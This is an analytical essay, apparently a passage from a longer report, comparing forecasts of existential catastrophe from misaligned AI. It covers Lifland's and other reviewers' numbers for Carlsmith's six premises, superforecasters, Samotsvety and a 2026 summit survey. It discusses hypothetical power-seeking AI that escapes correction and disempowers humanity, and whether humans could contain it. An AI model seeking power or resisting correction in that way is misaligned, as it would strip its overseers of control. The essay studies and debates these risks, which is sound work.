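In later notes on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith sets the goals of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and gaining the main benefits of superintelligence. He rejects the more demanding standard of building an AI to which people would happily hand unlimited power, which fits his earlier resistance to optimal outcomes. But he also asks whether a plan to avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents can last. Such a plan, he writes, must either prevent people from ever building them or eventually give way to a state in which people handle the problem or fail. This is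 very close to Lifland's question about stable states, although Carlsmith is defining success rather than estimating its probability.

### Do direct estimates come out higher?

If splitting the risk into six premises lowers people's estimates, their direct estimates of the whole risk should tend to be higher than the product of the probabilities they give the premises. Good Judgment's survey of superforecasters on Carlsmith's report asked whether the two differed and in which direction. In the final figures from May 2023, the median direct estimate was 1%, while the median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%.

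The gap is only weak evidence for Lifland and Soares's view, because the product of the median probabilities may not match the product of any one person's probabilities. For example, three forecasters might each assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% for both. Their own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The two results differ by a factor of more than four, even though all three forecasters are perfectly consistent.

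A fair test compares each person's direct estimate with the product of that person's estimates for the separate steps. Soares tried this on himself. His numbers for Carlsmith's three-step version gave 77%, and his numbers for all six steps gave 69%, which he took as a sign of the fallacy. The drop is in the direction he predicted, but it is small, and it comes from one person who already believed in the effect and chose his six-step numbers quickly.

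Daniel Kokotajlo's review has the largest discrepancy. He put the overall risk at 65%, but his premises multiply to 44%. The questionnaire asked for the probability that all six premises are true, so the two figures should agree. Given his 77% for Timelines, his other five premises would have had to average almost 97% to reach 65%, but they averaged about 89%. Kokotajlo was also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and may have raised his overall figure to correct for it. If so, the gap reflects his belief in the bias and isn't independent evidence of it. A mismatch also doesn't show which number is wrong. The blogger Harms was answering pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story too believable because they don't multiply the probabilities of its parts.

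The other reviews can't show whether this framing lowers estimates. Nine outside reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises, and all except Kokotajlo gave an overall figure close to the product of those probabilities. Most of them probably just multiplied, which would hide any difference between the product and the overall estimate they would have given directly. Lifland certainly did, since he answered the question about overall risk by writing out the multiplication. If the framing does lower estimates, it may have lowered his 30% too, and he published no figure that corrects for it.

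## How did his estimate compare with those of other reviewers and forecasters?

Lifland's 30% is the third highest of the twelve overall estimates in Carlsmith's public table of reviews, after those of Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo. The median is about 3%, a little below Carlsmith's original 5%. An academic economist who works on AI also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in this form.

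| Reviewer | Overall, by 2070 | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | above 77% | 85% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Lifland | 30% | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Levinstein | 12% | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Nanda | 9% | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% |
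| Tarsney | 3.5% | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Wallace | 2% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| Anonymous 2 | below 0.001% | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% |

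A dash means the table has no separate number for that premise. Soares used three steps instead of six, and gave 95% to each of the two steps after Timelines.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave identical numbers for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. Lifland had read Kokotajlo's review closely, so their agreement is probably not independent evidence for those numbers.

The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Thorstad's figure is tiny mostly because he gave low probabilities to two premises, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's numbers for those two and kept his own for the rest, his estimate would have been 0.7%.

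### Why the reviewers disagreed

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at an overall estimate of 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems would probably not be feasible by 2070, but his other estimates imply a 17% chance of disempowerment if they are. The engineer gave higher probabilities than Lifland for Timelines, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, but expected warning shots and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Replacing the engineer's 10% for High-Impact Failures with Lifland's 90% would raise the overall estimate from 2% to 20%.

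Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate", gave the same estimates as Carlsmith for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. He said he disagreed mainly about correction and catastrophe. He thought people would usually bring a misaligned system back under control, and that a system they failed to correct might have values only slightly different from human ones, or even better. But his 25% for Timelines lowered his result the most relative to Carlsmith's, by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2 for Disempowerment and 1.9 for Catastrophe.

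In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner compared misaligned AI to the badly behaved people, firms and states that already hold one another in check. His examples were China and Amazon, which are very powerful and have different goals from humanity as a whole. He expected defenders to have many capable AI tools, and thought they could tell one AI system to fight another. He thought that, as a last resort, governments could intercept shipments of computer chips or destroy a rogue system's data centres.

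Carlsmith replied that competition among powerful agents doesn't protect anyone too weak to take part. Chimpanzees, for example, have no power over what humans do, even though humans hold one another in check. He also doubted that people could safely use a misaligned system as a weapon. They would need to control its incentives, which is close to the original alignment problem, and they would have reason to give it more resources if they wanted it to win. He added that training takes the most computing power, so a trained system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips.

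The chimpanzee comparison rebuts the claim that competition alone is enough, but it doesn't show that people would fall behind, because chimpanzees never had tools comparable to their rivals'. Carlsmith acknowledged that people might keep up for a while using weaker AI systems, computer security and control over chips, but he called this "a temporary fix if it works at all".

Two of Carlsmith's replies contain arguments similar to the main ones Lifland later used for much higher estimates of High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, though Carlsmith gave them less weight. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that failures would be correlated, because if nobody knew how to align APS systems, everyone who built them would build misaligned ones. He also suspected that few systems would be capable enough to frighten the world into a moratorium but too weak to take over.

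Garfinkel gave Alignment Difficulty 15%, a fifth of Lifland's estimate. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He distrusted describing AI systems in terms of "objectives", and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

Garfinkel also questioned what the word "system" would refer to. Engineering on the scale of the International Space Station takes thousands of people and many separate pieces of software. An AI that automated such work might likewise consist of many distinct parts, and it might fail more like an institution than a single mind. He was more optimistic about that case, partly because keeping humans involved at certain points could work better. Carlsmith agreed that the risk would be lower if power-seeking emerged only from the interaction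 of the parts. But he suspected that much of the important thinking would happen inside individual parts, where the usual alignment problems could return.

This objection applies to Lifland's reasons for his 75% estimate, because his analogy of a child hiring an adult to run a company assumes one capable agent and fits a company staffed by many limited systems much less well. However, Garfinkel said the report changed his mind most by explaining why people might knowingly use misaligned systems. That danger doesn't depend on whether the AI is one agent or many parts.

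### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

Twenty-one superforecasters read the report and, working alone, filled in a questionnaire much like the one Lifland used. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the group could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and where other superforecasters could add their own. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

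| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 75% | 58% | 42% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 30% | 1% | – |

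These products of medians are only a rough guide to where the disagreement lies. The superforecasters' first three medians multiply to 42%, almost the same as Lifland's 44% and twice Carlsmith's 21%. On Alignment Difficulty alone, their median was about halfway between Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates, one percentage point closer to Lifland's.

They disagreed with Lifland about what would happen after people had built these systems. They gave High-Impact Failures a probability of 25%, compared with his 90%. Their largest difference was on Disempowerment, where their 5% was a sixteenth of his 80%. Their numbers imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%, but almost no chance that the damage ends in permanent disempowerment.

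Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level abilities. They gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of out-of-control AGI causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% covers another 130 years and is conditional on AGI arriving, so it isn't directly comparable to their 1% or Lifland's 30%.

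Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that the project had changed his mind somewhat, but not much. Few of the arguments in the written reviews persuaded him. He wasn't sure how far to trust the numbers without persuasive arguments behind them, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the Catastrophe premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics.

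Lifland accepted that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his own view, so to be consistent he had to become at least somewhat less confident when they gave lower ones. He added that much of the disagreement is about how to weigh the considerations, and that good forecasters may be strongest at this even when their written arguments don't show it. That is a good reason not to dismiss the superforecasters' 1% estimate just because their reviews were unpersuasive.

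Other projects have found a similar divide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 12%. One participant later objected that there was hardly any arguing in their part of the tournament. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried experts put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

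In September 2022, Lifland said he gave most weight to the views of individuals with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk, and named Carlsmith as an example. He ranked Samotsvety's combined forecasts second and a superforecaster average third, but admitted he was biased towards Samotsvety, his own group. In a later EA Forum comment, he said nobody had established that superforecasters systematically outperform domain experts.

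Forecasters' recent record on AI somewhat supports Lifland's caution. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

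One group of forecasters came fairly close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose respondents were not specifically superforecasters. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and AI scored 72.6%.

Todd's finding is about the pace of AI progress, which affects Carlsmith's argument mainly through the Timelines premise. The superforecasters' 80% for that premise was already above Lifland's 65%, and raising it to 100% would increase their overall estimate by only a quarter. Faster progress might matter more for Disempowerment, because people would have less time to learn from each failure. But a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how well governments and companies respond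 to a disaster.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

Lifland's forecasts were much closer to those of his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, than to the superforecasters'. On 9 September 2022, three weeks before he posted the review, Samotsvety published a combined forecast of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Lifland's forecast for that event was 35%. His 30% estimate is less comparable because it had a deadline of 2070 and required all six of Carlsmith's premises to hold. The group's forecast also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before APS systems arrived.

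Eleven people gave forecasts, probably including Lifland, since he thanked ten others for theirs. The forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%. He combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

He also calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. It was 14%, even though they gave transformative AI a higher chance by 2100 than the whole group did (86% against 81%). Five people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the difference between 14% and the whole group's 25% suggests that the group's figure partly reflects the community from which it drew members.

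Most of the forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, though some may only have skimmed it or watched a presentation. They discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone gave disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at least a 5% chance, and many gave it 10% or more. He said this had somewhat influenced his own view.

Samotsvety also forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070, with a combined estimate of 38%, or 23% among the five members with less background in effective altruism. The superforecasters' nearest equivalent was 6%. The two groups defined AGI differently, and Samotsvety counted any catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate misuse. Those differences could explain some of the sixfold gap between 38% and 6%, but probably not all of it.

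### How people received the review

Carlsmith gave the review more public attention than anyone else did. He replied in the Google document to Lifland's complaint about framing, and his table summarises Lifland's objections. No other reviewer appears to have responded publicly. Most had finished their own reviews before Lifland published his, although Ben Levinstein's was added to the list in July 2023.

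Lifland's LessWrong post of the review had 67 points and no comments on his profile, elifland, by late May 2025. An overview of technical alignment research posted a month before the review had 413 points and 90 comments. The review's format may have discouraged replies, since readers had to open a long questionnaire and know Carlsmith's report well enough to follow it.

Lifland repeated his argument in a discussion of an essay by Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. Grace had listed gaps in the usual case for AI risk and described how things might turn out well if each gap mattered. She considered the risk a reasonable concern but didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. A commenter suggested listing the obstacles to each of her hopeful scenarios, which might make survival look much harder. Lifland agreed "directionally" and quoted his review's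 complaint about Carlsmith's framing, but the exchange produced no new estimate.

### Lifland's later estimates

Lifland doesn't seem to have published new estimates for the six premises since his review. In early 2023 he told Gooen only that his 30% estimate might now be 35% or 40%, and much of his later forecasting has been about when powerful AI will arrive.

Lifland gave his more recent views in AXRP's *50* (2026), an August 2026 episode of a podcast on AI risk research. His median date for AI that outperforms top human experts at essentially every cognitive task was 2035, and he said he might soon move it to 2034. That standard is more demanding than Carlsmith's for APS systems, so Lifland would presumably now give the Timelines premise well over 65%. If he gave it 85%, for example, and kept his 2022 numbers for the other premises, his overall risk estimate would be 39%, but he may have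 changed those numbers too.

Lifland also told AXRP that he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%. He thought keeping people alive would take very few of such a system's resources, and that it might care about them slightly. This estimate concerns what an AI would do after taking control, so it isn't a lower estimate of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control even if people survive.

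His numbers can be compared with a February 2026 survey of people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work. Before the summit, the organisers asked them to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

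The survey covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while Lifland's 35% estimate from 2022 covered only misaligned AI over the same period. Even so, his figure was above the survey's median and close to its mean. Some respondents said that permanent disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survive, so the survey may include futures that Lifland would not count. Most attendees had chosen to work on these dangers because they already took them seriously, and critics said the survey drew too heavily on one circle of like-minded people. The survey shows that Lifland's estimate is ordinary among people who work on existential risk, but not how it compares with the views of AI researchers in general.
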